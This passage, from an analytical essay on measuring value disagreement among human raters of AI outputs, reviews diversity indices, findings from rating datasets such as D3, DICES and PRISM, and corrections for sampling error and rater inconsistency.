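Suppose a pool is split evenly between two countries, and people disagree 43% of the time with compatriots and 55% of the time with people from the other country. The overall rate is 49%, of which the between-group part is 6 points. A second pool is also split evenly between two countries, but both countries have the same distribution of answers, and any two people disagree 60% of the time. Its between-group part is zero. Raters in the second pool disagree more, but an index built on differences between countries would rank the first pool higher, and F would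 be 0.50 for both.

An analyst can correct this by replacing the 1s in the similarity table with the rate at which members of each group agree with each other. National surveys supply these rates for many countries, so a developer could estimate a pool's disagreement before hiring anyone, though the estimate would depend on the raters resembling their compatriots. Once the raters have answered the questions themselves, the analyst can calculate the total disagreement from their answers without using group labels.

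### Why a small share can still matter

Desmet and colleagues leave open the possibility that differences between ethnic groups are important. They distinguish three possible sources of hostility in a society. If people dislike those whose values differ from their own, whatever their ethnicity, cultural diversity should predict conflict. If they dislike other ethnic groups as such, ethnic fractionalization should predict it. If they dislike other ethnic groups only to the extent that those groups hold different values, conflict should be predicted by the overlap between ethnicity and culture, which FST and χ² measure.

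The researchers compared these explanations by entering all three measures in a statistical model of civil war covering up to 69 countries from 1945 to 1999. Ethnic fractionalization had no significant effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in χ² was associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in the probability that a country was in civil war in a given year, about 15% of the average of 14.2%. The same increase in cultural diversity was associated with about 10% less war. In the published version of their paper, Desmet and colleagues add that public goods are worse where ethnicity and culture overlap more. The American Economic Association names India and Thailand among the countries with high overlap.

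The war result is only suggestive. When χ² was the only one of the three measures in the model, its estimated effect was about half as large. The surveys also took place between 1981 and 2008, after many of the wars, and a war between ethnic groups could itself drive their values apart. Desmet and colleagues limited the analysis to questions whose diversity stays stable over time, and then to wars after 1970 and respondents born before 1950. The effect of χ² remained, at 10% and 13%. But they concede that war could alter values in either direction, so similar estimates can't rule out an effect of war on values.

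They compare their finding with a dispute in genetics. In 1972 Richard Lewontin pointed out that differences between races make up a very small part of human genetic variation, and questioned the concept of race on that basis. A. W. F. Edwards, Richard Dawkins and others replied that a small part of the variation can still be important.

A simple example supports the reply, up to a point. Suppose groups A and B answer 100 unrelated questions, and on each one 40% of A and 60% of B say yes. Members of A will typically say yes about 40 times and members of B about 60 times, with a standard deviation of about 5. Guessing that anyone with more than 50 yes answers belongs to B, and everyone else to A, would be right about 98% of the time. Yet two people from the same group would still disagree on 48 questions on average, almost as many as the 52 for two people from different groups.

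The 48 and the 52 are the relevant figures for measuring value disagreement, and the evidence on civil war doesn't change that. Desmet and colleagues found that overlap and cultural diversity had opposite relationships with war, which is a good reason not to substitute one for the other. A high FST in a rater pool shows that group labels carry information about values. It doesn't show that raters disagree often, and they may still disagree often when FST is low.

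FST is relevant to who loses when a developer trains on the majority's choice. Take two pools in which 30% of raters dissent on every question, so that two random raters disagree 42% of the time in both. In the first pool, the dissenters are a fresh random 30% each time, so FST is about 0 and everyone gets their preferred response on about 70% of questions. In the second, the dissenters are always the same ethnic group, so FST is 1 and that group never gets its preferred response. A developer worried about a group that always loses would need to report FST, the between-group share of disagreement, alongside the total.

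## Which facts about raters predict how they rate AI outputs?

Population surveys record how people answer questions about topics such as abortion or obedience in children, not how they would judge a chatbot's reply. Some datasets of ratings also record facts about the raters, and researchers have used these datasets to find which facts predict the ratings.

### Demographics and cultural zones in eight datasets

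Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records to find their eight safety datasets. Raters judged AI outputs in four of them. The other four cover online comments and, in one case, a list of harmful topics.

For each dataset the researchers fitted a multilevel model, which treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

A rater's effect is how much higher or lower they generally rate than other people, and the rater variance is the variance of these effects. For yes-or-no ratings, the model predicts the log-odds of a yes instead. The researchers added the raters' age, gender and, where the dataset had it, ethnicity to the model, and measured how much the rater variance fell. A fall of 5% means that demographics account for 5% of the stable differences between raters. They repeated this with each rater's cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map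 in place of demographics, and then added zone to the model with demographics.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Demographics | Cultural zone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.90% | 2.56% | −0.27% (n.s.) |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.43% (n.s.) | 18.43% | 18.51% |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 2.73% | 1.42% | 1.11% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.41% | 7.61% | 6.53% |
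| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.52% (n.s.) | 1.72% (n.s.) | 2.11% (n.s.) |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 0.80% | 5.22% | 4.82% |
| CREHate | Toxic comments | 5.58% | 0.40% (n.s.) | 1.12% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | 1.59% | 3.26% | 3.20% |
| Average | | 5.25% | 5.08% | 4.64% |

The entries marked "n.s." come from models that did not fit significantly better than the simpler ones. On average, demographics and zone look about equally informative, and zone keeps most of its predictive value when the model already includes a rater's age, gender and ethnicity.

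The averages for zone depend heavily on CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged a different set of images. If Japanese raters report more stereotypes than Brazilian raters, the difference may come from the images rather than the raters. Without CulturalFrames, the averages are 5.36% for demographics, 3.17% for zone and 2.66% for zone added to demographics. Zone still has some predictive value, but it no longer matches demographics.

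### Why D3 and DIVE give opposite answers

In D3, zone accounts for more than six times as much rater variance as demographics. In DIVE, demographics account for more than three times as much as zone, and zone adds nothing once demographics are in the model.

Recruitment probably explains most of this. D3's 4,309 raters live in 21 countries, and the dataset doesn't record ethnicity, so its "demographics" are only age and gender. DIVE's 636 raters all live in Britain or the United States but were born in 50 countries. They were recruited in nearly equal numbers from three age groups, with a balanced mix of ethnicities. Ethnicity and zone also overlap in DIVE, because a rater born in India will usually count as South Asian, and the model can't attribute the same difference to both labels.

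A label such as country can explain differences in ratings only if the recruited raters vary on it. In a study of a thousand raters from one country, country would predict nothing. The near-equal averages of 5.25% and 5.08% therefore reflect how raters were recruited for the eight datasets at least as much as how culture and demographics influence ratings, and adding a ninth dataset could change them considerably.

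### What rater variance leaves out

These percentages are also shares of the variance between raters, which is only part of the total variance in ratings. In D3, the variance is 0.43 for raters, 0.43 for items and their topics, and 1.11 for the remainder. Raters therefore account for about 22% of the total, and zone accounts for 5.22% of that, or roughly 1.1% of all the variance in ratings. In DIVE, demographics account for about 1.9% of all the variance.

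Expected ratings differ between zones. On D3's five-point scale, raters in the African-Islamic zone score comments 0.30 points higher than raters in the English-speaking zone, and raters in the Confucian zone score them 0.19 points lower, so the African-Islamic and Confucian zones differ by about half a point. But rater effects within a zone have a standard deviation of 0.64 points, so two people from the same zone often differ by more than that.

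A more serious limitation is that the rater effect measures only a rater's overall strictness. Suppose one rater objects to insults against religion but not to swearing, and another has the opposite view. If each flags ten comments out of twenty, they have the same rater effect, even if they never agree. Their disagreement goes into the remainder, along with careless clicks, and there is no way to separate the two because each rater judged each item only once.

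The remainder is 56% of the variance in D3 and 57% in DIVE, and some unknown part of it is value disagreement. Strictness only partly reflects values, since people also use rating scales differently. The results of Saakyan and colleagues are good evidence that zone and demographics predict strictness, but they provide little evidence about which raters disagree with each other on particular items.

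### Position on the map instead of zone

The main analysis groups countries into cultural zones, so it ignores how similar the zones are to each other. In an appendix, Saakyan and colleagues replaced the zones with each country's scores on the two axes of the map. Instead of fitting a separate average for each zone, this model predicts ratings from a country's position, so countries close together on the map must have similar expected ratings. If the axes predict ratings as well as zones do, distance on the map contains information that group labels don't.

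The table compares models that use the traditional-secular axis, the survival-self-expression axis, both, or both with an interaction. It gives the change in AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Negative numbers are improvements over a model with no cultural information.

| Dataset | Zones | Best version of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | −195.93 | −119.96 |
| CulturalFrames | −41.62 | −29.88 |
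| PRISM | −7.26 | 1.80 |
| DICES-990 | −6.23 | −6.23 |
| Severity | −41.68 | −46.43 |
| DIVE | −7.52 | −13.98 |
| CREHate | 0.38 | −9.13 |
| NLPositionality | 4.37 | −2.19 |

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that zones fit better in most of the datasets, but this seems to rest on a misprint. The main text gives the zone result for NLPositionality as 4.37, while the appendix gives −4.37. AIC values elsewhere in the appendix (5273.4 without zones, 5277.7 with them) show that zones made the fit worse, so the negative sign is correct. With the sign corrected, zones fit better in three datasets and the axes fit better in four. DICES-990 is a tie because its raters live only in the United States and India, so every method divides them the same way.

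The axes had an advantage because the table takes the best of four versions, but they still clearly lost to zones in D3, which has the most ratings and the most deliberate balance between regions. Zones reduced rater variance there by 5.22% and the axes by 3.23%, so a similarity measure based on map positions would miss more than a third of the reduction that zones achieve. The map's four quadrants reduced variance by 5.52%, even though they use only the signs of the axes' two scores. Ratings evidently don't change linearly across the map.

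CREHate's raters come from five countries, which the zones reduce to two groups and the quadrants to three. Zones predicted almost nothing, while the quadrants and the pair of axes each reduced rater variance by about 2.3%. This mildly favours similarity, since the zones merged countries that the map positions kept separate and whose raters behaved differently.

### Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe

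For a developer, raters' average strictness matters less than which outputs a narrow pool of raters would let through. Saakyan and colleagues therefore counted the items that raters in only one quadrant of the map would call unsafe.

For each item, they estimated the probability H that a majority of a quadrant would find it unsafe, treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first and then updating on the votes. A quadrant needed at least three raters on the item, and those raters could not all be of the same gender or age group or, in DIVE and Severity, the same ethnicity. A quadrant's score is its own H multiplied by 1 − H for each of the other quadrants. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score is above 0.5.

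In one of their examples, an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, none of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found the comment offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant did. H is 0.002 for the secular quadrant and 0.984 for the traditional one, so the traditional quadrant's score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

Across six datasets, an average of 10.5% of items were culturally sensitive when the threshold for counting them as such was 0.5. The rate was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3. It was also 11.1% in NLPositionality, but that is one item out of nine. The average fell to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% at 0.9.

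Chance could produce many of these items. Suppose three raters from each of two quadrants judge an item, and each rater has a 50% chance of calling it unsafe. If the quadrants' counts of unsafe votes are 3–0, 3–1 or 2–0, the score is above 0.5, and one of these splits occurs 22% of the time even though the quadrants have identical opinions. At a threshold of 0.7, only 3–0 counts, and it occurs 3% of the time. More raters make such chance splits rarer, except on items where opinion is close to evenly split. Saakyan and colleagues do not report how many items the method would flag if they assigned raters to quadrants at random, which would have been the natural comparison.

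Chance is not the whole explanation, though. In D3, raters in the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant were alone in objecting to 289 items, while those in the secular, self-expressive quadrant were alone in objecting to 126. Both quadrants had enough raters on about the same number of items, so chance should have affected them equally. In DICES-990, the counts were 107 and 23. Part of the gap may still come from how strict raters were or how they used the scale, because most of the datasets with graded ratings counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe. So 10% is better read as a rough upper estimate for these datasets than as the share of unsafe content that a typical developer would miss.

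Knowing a rater's quadrant doesn't make their judgements easy to predict. The researchers described each quadrant's values to two small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash, and asked how each quadrant would judge an item. They also trained two open models on the ratings themselves. On DICES-990 and CREHate, the models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe", but none consistently beat it on D3, the only dataset in this test with all four quadrants.

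### Agreement inside a group and across groups

To find out who agrees with whom about particular items, one has to compare pairs of raters. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *GRASP*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. They calculated it for pairs inside a group and used a matching statistic for pairs made up of one member and one outsider. The Group Association Index (GAI) is the ratio:

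GAI = agreement inside the group / agreement across groups

A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and a value below 1 means the opposite. At 1, they agree with both equally. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among raters and recalculated it. This keeps each person's ratings together, so the test doesn't treat hundreds of judgements by one person as independent evidence.

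The researchers applied the index to DICES-350, where every rater judged every chatbot conversation. All the raters live in the United States, and 104 remained after 19 were removed as unreliable.

| Group | Raters | Agreement inside | Agreement across | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
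| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |

Neither gender nor age alone had a significant GAI. Latine raters were the only ethnic group that did, at 1.14. Combining ethnicity with gender revealed differences that had averaged out among White raters as a whole. White men formed a cohesive group that called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, while White women agreed with each other less than they did with everyone else.

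Some of these groups have only nine members, and only the result for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that measures of agreement based on the distribution of votes gave much higher values than alpha did.

For D3, the researchers divided raters into eight regions. GAI was highest for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31), and close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere (1.04) and the Sinosphere (1.00). Alpha within a region never exceeded 0.15. So two people from the same region agree only slightly more than they would by chance, and not much more than two people from different regions.

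GAI values below 1 are a problem for C. If similarity is calculated as agreement between groups divided by agreement within them, it is roughly the reciprocal of GAI, or about 1.8 for Asian women and everyone else. If the analyst caps it at 1, Asian women appear in C as identical to the rest of the pool, even though they are unusually varied.

### Profiles of individual values

If groups predict ratings poorly, descriptions of individuals may do better. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) tested this with value profiles, which are short written descriptions of what a person seems to care about. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote each rater's profile from some of their ratings. A second model, trained on other raters, then predicted the rater's remaining ratings. It was given either no information about the rater, all their demographics, their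 value profile, or the raw ratings that Gemini had been given.

The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a rater reduced prediction error compared with knowing nothing about the rater. Raw ratings helped most. Value profiles kept over 70% of that benefit in each of the four large datasets. Demographics gave a small and generally insignificant benefit except in OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' political opinions, where party and ideology predict a great deal. In the other four datasets with demographics, profiles were more informative than demographics, although the results for PRISM and one other dataset were noisy.

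Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters, assigning each person to whichever of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. In DICES-990, two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information and did better than grouping raters by country. In OpinionQA, four clusters did better than grouping by ideology and largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives, but the DICES clusters cut across every demographic group. A developer who balanced the DICES pool by age, gender and ethnicity would therefore not have controlled the division that mattered most for its ratings.

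This evidence is limited because the profiles come from the ratings. One model summarizes how a person judged one set of conversations, and another uses the summary to predict how the same person judged others. The summary would help even if it contained nothing about values. One DICES cluster has "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other a "Strong reaction to overt negativity", which is close to saying that some raters are lenient and others strict. The experiment shows that individuals are consistent and that a paragraph of text can record how, but not that a developer could have learned the same thing from a questionnaire before hiring anyone.

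In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyze ratings from D3, whose raters had also answered a questionnaire about their moral foundations, a psychological scheme that includes care, equality and other concerns. They split the raters at random into two halves and fitted a model to each, with demographics, country, moral foundations, features of the text and many interactions between them. Care, the importance people give to protecting others from harm, was the only rater characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. Age, gender and country predicted ratings only in combination with other variables.

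This supports measuring values directly, since care is measured with questions about morality and not inferred from the ratings. However, it is one trait in one dataset. In another of their datasets, the strongest predictors of how toxic people found a comment were their answers to two questions that nearly repeat the toxicity question: whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought a moderator should remove it.

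### Why studies of demographics disagree

Many studies find that raters' demographics affect their ratings, but others don't. Maurer and colleagues cite work on harmful language that found significant effects of country of residence, race, gender and age, and other work that found none. Results are also mixed on whether demographics help models predict individual ratings. Some models improve when they receive demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) gave a model a separate layer for each demographic group, but Maurer and colleagues list this study among those without convincing evidence of a benefit. Saakyan and colleagues cite later work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) for the view that raters' individual behaviour predicts labels better than demographics do.

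Some of the conflict between findings comes from statistical method. An earlier study of POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, found that gender and age mattered. When Maurer and colleagues analysed the same ratings, no demographic characteristic had an effect by itself. They suggest the difference may come from the rater effect they added to the model. In POPQUORN, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, about 50 each. Without a rater effect, a model treats 50 harsh ratings from one strict older woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about older women.

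Their own method has the opposite bias. It shrinks small effects towards zero and keeps only those that clearly differ from zero, so when it finds no demographic effects, that rules out only large ones. Saakyan and colleagues also included rater effects and still found that demographics improved the fit in six of eight datasets.

Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out. In D3, women's and men's average ratings differ by only 0.03 points. But when Saakyan and colleagues let the effect of gender vary by zone, women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. A study of either zone alone would find a clear gender effect, but pooling all the zones would hide it. Maurer and colleagues found something similar for age in a hate-speech dataset, where older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives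 but higher ratings among liberals. Saakyan and colleagues found significant interactions between zone and demographics only in D3, which they point out is also the only dataset balanced by age and gender within each zone.

Most of these findings are compatible if demographic effects are real but small. An effect that accounts for 1% or 2% of the variation will be statistically significant in a dataset with 30,000 ratings but almost useless for guessing how one person will rate one item. Desmet and colleagues found that ethnicity likewise has a significant but small effect in the World Values Survey. Politics seems to be the main exception, at least among Americans answering political questions.

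### The comparison nobody has run

This research tests which groupings or descriptions of raters predict their ratings, but not whether discounting similar pairs improves an index of diversity. Zone could predict ratings well even if C, which is calculated from distances between zones, did no better than F. No published study seems to calculate C, F and the group count for the same rater pools and check which of them tracks disagreement.

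D3 could support such a study. Its 4,554 comments come in batches of about 35, and at least 24 people rated each batch in full, including at least three from each of the eight regions. The average rater judged 35 comments, or one batch. An analyst could therefore estimate similarities from some batches and measure disagreement in others. The test wouldn't be circular because the second set would have new comments and new raters.

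The cleanest comparison would hold the simpler indices constant. All the raters should come from one batch, because some batches will contain more contentious comments than others. The analyst forms each pool by taking three raters from each of four regions. Eight regions allow 70 such pools, all with a group count of 4 and an F of 0.75. The group count and F therefore predict the same disagreement for every pool, while C is low for pools from similar regions and high for pools from dissimilar ones. For each pool, the analyst calculates how often two of its twelve members disagree about whether a comment is offensive. If disagreement rises with C, the discount adds information that the other indices lack.

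To compare how well the group count and F predict disagreement, the analyst could draw pools of six raters from two, three or six regions, which gives F values of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. The analyst could then fit a line for each index on half the batches, use it to predict disagreement in the other half, and check which index's predictions were closest.

At least four other choices would need testing alongside the standard C:

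- similarities from the World Values Survey, which a developer can get before hiring anyone, against similarities from ratings in other batches;
- more than one rule for turning distance into similarity, because the rule can change the ranking of pools;
- a version of C that uses each region's measured agreement with itself in place of 1;
- the individual index G, calculated from the raters' answers about their moral foundations.

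The version with measured self-agreement may well perform better than the standard one. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that alpha ranges from 0.087 to 0.143 within regions but only from 0.087 to 0.113 across them. The second range is narrower partly because each figure averages over seven other regions, but the contrast still suggests that how much people disagree with others in their own region varies at least as much as how much regions differ from each other.

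Drawing thousands of pools would make the test look more powerful than it is. Every value of C comes from the same 28 similarities between pairs of regions, so if those line up with disagreement by chance, the error will affect all the pools. Using D3's 21 countries would give 210 pairs, but with fewer raters for each. In either case, the analyst should shuffle the region or country names in the similarity table many times, recalculate C each time, and check that the real table predicts disagreement better than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

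The effect is also likely to be small. In a D3 pool drawn half from the African-Islamic zone and half from the Confucian zone, the variances that Saakyan and colleagues report give an expected squared difference of about 3.16 between two members' ratings of the same comment. About 3.04 of this comes from differences within zones and 0.12 from the gap between the zone averages. In a pool drawn half from the English-speaking zone and half from the West and South Asian zone, whose averages are only 0.15 points apart, the total is about 3.05. F is 0.50 for both pools, and even an index that used the exact zone averages would predict a difference of only about 3.5% between them. Zones may also disagree about particular comments, which would add to this difference, and the test would measure how much.

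D3's raters judged how offensive comments posted online by people were, rather than choosing between two responses, so a good result there would need to be repeated on AI outputs. DICES-350 would suit a test with ethnic groups because every rater rated every item, but all its raters live in the United States. DIVE, which has about 32 raters per image, could be used to check for a false positive. Zone adds nothing beyond demographics in that dataset, so if a C based on countries of birth still appeared to predict disagreement there, ethnicity would be the more likely reason.

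## Where do the assumptions fail for rater populations?

Researchers designed similarity-discounted indices for whole countries, where each group contains thousands or millions of people. A rater pool is much smaller, its members chose to join, and the evidence about their values often consists of clicks and slider positions. C treats the members of a group as alike, and it relies on several other assumptions that are doubtful here.

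### Raters resemble their country or group

Similarities taken from national surveys may not apply to raters, who have signed up to a platform, usually read English, and find the pay worth their time.

This self-selection damages C mainly when it is stronger in one country than in another. Suppose 20% of adults in country X and 70% in country Y think abortion can be justified. If the raters from both countries are 10 points more permissive than their compatriots, the gap is still 50 points. If instead 55% of X's raters and 75% of Y's raters hold that view, the gap shrinks to 20 points. The squared gap, which determines the between-group part of disagreement, is then 0.04 instead of 0.25, so an index based on the national figures would make that part about six times too large.

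Selection seems likely to differ between countries, and national distances will probably overstate the differences between raters more often than they understate them. Community Alignment's raters needed some English, and most had a post-secondary qualification. Such people are common in the United States but a minority in India. Since populations tend to become more secular and self-expressive with education, the Indian raters probably differ more from their national average than the American raters do from theirs. This is an inference from the raters' backgrounds, and a direct test would compare their answers with their compatriots' answers to the same questions.

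Survey researchers usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which counts people from under-represented categories more heavily. This works only if the categories predict the values being measured, and they may not. Community Alignment's American raters were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they were still more than twice as likely to lean left as right. In the 76 countries that Desmet and colleagues studied, age, sex, education and income together explained very little of the variation in people's answers. If people who join platforms differ in values from people of the same age and education who don't, weighting can't correct for the difference.

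A better fix is to include some of the survey's questions in the sign-up form and use the raters' answers to calculate distances. Zhang and colleagues' survey offers another benchmark, because they showed value-laden responses to representative samples in five countries. A developer could show the same responses to raters from those countries and see whether they choose differently. But many groups in a rater pool are tiny. If 30% of PRISM's nineteen Nigerian-born participants agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide most differences from the national average.

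### The similarities are known

Sampling error makes the measured distance between two groups uncertain and, on average, too large. Two small samples will rarely give identical answers, even if they come from groups with identical values.

Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B would say yes to a question. The true gap is 0.2, so the squared gap is 0.04. A developer asks ten raters from each group. The share who say yes in a sample of n people varies around the true share p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.24/10 = 0.024 for each group. The errors in the two samples are independent, so their variances add:

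expected squared gap = 0.04 + 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.088

Sampling error inflates the measured gap between small groups of raters. If two populations were both split 50–50 on a yes/no question, samples of ten raters from each would give an average squared gap of 0.05 between their proportions, the same as a real difference of 22 percentage points. With three raters from each, it would be 0.17, equivalent to 41 points. In PRISM, the 51 least represented birth countries average fewer than four participants each.

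The error therefore inflates C a lot for a pool of many small groups but hardly at all for a pool of five large ones. Without a correction, C moves back towards the group count. Arbitrary labels can also affect C again, because two identical halves of a group will look different in small samples.

The inflation comes from pairing raters with themselves. The squared gap on a yes-or-no question equals the rate of disagreement between the groups minus the average rate within them, here 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The usual formula for the within-group rate is based on pairs drawn with replacement. With ten raters in a group, a tenth of those pairs are the same person twice, which counts as agreement, so the estimate averages 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432. Between-group pairs always contain two different people, so that rate stays at 0.52 and the difference becomes 0.088. Counting only pairs of different people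 within each group brings the average estimate back to 0.48 and removes the bias.

*Assessing the Variety of a Concept Space Using an Unbiased Estimate* (Majumder, Pal and Chakrabarti, 2024) applies the same correction to engineering designs. In one example, two of five water pump designs use centrifugal force and three use positive displacement. The correction raises F from 0.48 under the usual formula to 0.60. With only two designs, one of each kind, it raises F from 0.5 to 1.

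An unbiased estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single question. If four of the ten raters from A and six of the ten from B say yes, the corrected squared gap is −0.013, although the true squared gap can't be negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would reintroduce the upward bias, so the analyst should average over many questions first. For a single question with ten raters per group, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.11, nearly three times the true value of 0.04. Averaging over 100 unrelated questions with similar gaps would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.011. Answers to real questions are correlated, so the reduction would be smaller.

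Another repair, partial pooling, borrows information from similar groups. It estimates a country's share of yes answers as a weighted average of the country's own sample and the average for its cultural zone:

estimate = w × (country's sample) + (1 − w) × (zone average)

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + v), where τ² is the variance of the true shares among the zone's countries and v is the sampling variance. Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 0.01. For a country with ten raters, v is about 0.024 and w is 0.29. If eight of the ten say yes and the zone average is 50%, the estimate is 59%. With 300 raters and the same 80% saying yes, w would be 0.93 and the estimate 78%.

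Partial pooling has the opposite bias. It pulls the estimates for small groups towards each other, so the distances between them are too small unless the analyst adds the remaining uncertainty back. It can also pull a group towards the wrong neighbours, as would happen if Filipino raters were pooled with the rest of the "Latin America" zone. For C, the unbiased estimator seems better because C adds up many distances, whose errors partly cancel. Partial pooling is more useful for estimating how far apart two particular groups are.

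### Ratings express values

Suppose two raters have the same values, but each gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. They disagree whenever exactly one of them errs, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Errors can also hide real disagreement, because two people with opposite views will give the same answer if one of them slips. If every rater errs independently at rate e on yes-or-no questions, then

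observed disagreement = 2e(1 − e) + (1 − 2e)² × true disagreement

If e is 10%, pools with true disagreement rates of 10% and 40% would have observed rates of 24% and 44%. The errors make both pools look more diverse and shrink the observed difference between them from 30 percentage points to 19.

Repeat ratings allow a correction. A rater who judges the same item twice will contradict their first answer at a rate of 2e(1 − e). Calling this rate R gives

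true disagreement = (observed disagreement − R)/(1 − 2R)

For the second pool, (0.436 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36) is 0.40, the true rate. A developer could estimate R by showing each rater a few items again later.

Few preference datasets contain repeated ratings by the same person, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs in PRISM where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale, which they counted as inconsistent. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

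In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without holding an opinion. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They report that content strongly predicted the classification, with greetings producing only non-attitudes, but this is nearly true by definition because they had used content to tell the two categories apart. PRISM participants also scored up to four opening replies at once, so some may have given a plain greeting a lower score because a warmer one appeared beside it.

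The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The paper's headline figure for PluriHarms, 36%, is less informative because it includes four pairs in which the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

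Removing inconsistent raters can remove values along with noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points lower for harm than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. Part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter makes the remaining pool stricter. Correcting the disagreement rate with R keeps everyone in the pool, so it seems preferable for measuring diversity, although real raters don't all err at the same rate.

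Repeat ratings can't show whether raters understand the task in the same way. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be perfectly consistent, but they will disagree because they read the task differently. To discover this, the developer would have to ask them how they understood it.

Groups can also use a rating scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied people who scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters had separately marked the same images as safe or unsafe. For each score, the researchers calculated how often the trained raters had marked images with that score as unsafe. If every step on the scale means something, this share should rise with the score. They also measured how well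 the scores separated unsafe images from safe ones overall.

Latinx and East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups, but a higher score from them was a weaker sign of a more serious violation. For East Asian raters as a whole, the share of unsafe images did not consistently rise as scores went from 1 to 3. Depending on the raters, a difference between a 2 and a 3 may therefore reflect disagreement about values or only different scoring habits.

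Black raters scored lowest on both measures when Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other crowd raters, but not when they compared each group with the trained raters. So a group can look unresponsive because its judgements differ from the majority's. Anyone who used such a measure to screen raters would need to choose the reference raters carefully, and the researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

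A common correction subtracts each rater's average score and divides by the spread of their scores. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that people often use scales in ways too complicated for such adjustments. The correction also erases real differences in strictness, some of which come from values. Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids most of the problem. A rater who would score two responses 60 and 70 and a rater who would score them 10 and 95 will both choose the second.

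### One similarity serves all topics

Two groups of raters may agree about violence but disagree about religion. Suppose one pool is split evenly between two such groups, whose similarity is 0.95 on prompts about violence and 0.40 on prompts about religion. A second pool is split evenly between two other groups, whose similarity is 0.70 on both topics.

| Pool | C on violence | C on religion | Average |
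|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities of 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Similarity of 0.70 on both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two pools are about equally diverse on average, but the first is twice as diverse on religion and the second is six times as diverse on violence. The average would therefore mislead a developer collecting ratings of violent content.

The average correctly summarizes expected disagreement if the topic weights match the mix of prompts in the dataset. C is a weighted sum of similarities, so averaging the similarities over topics gives the same result as averaging C. In this example, the first pool has the higher C only when more than about 45% of the prompts concern religion. But an index based on the World Values Survey weights topics by the survey's mix of questions, few of which are about the things people ask a chatbot.

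Which groups differ also seems to depend on the task. No age group stood out in DICES-350's ratings of chatbot safety. But in D3's ratings of offensiveness, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that raters aged 18 to 30 agreed with each other more than with outsiders (a GAI of 1.07), while those aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less than with outsiders (0.85). The comparison is imperfect because D3 has far more raters, from many more countries. Age may matter more for offensiveness, or D3 may be large enough to reveal a small effect. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence, because they found that the same people's priorities can reverse between topics.

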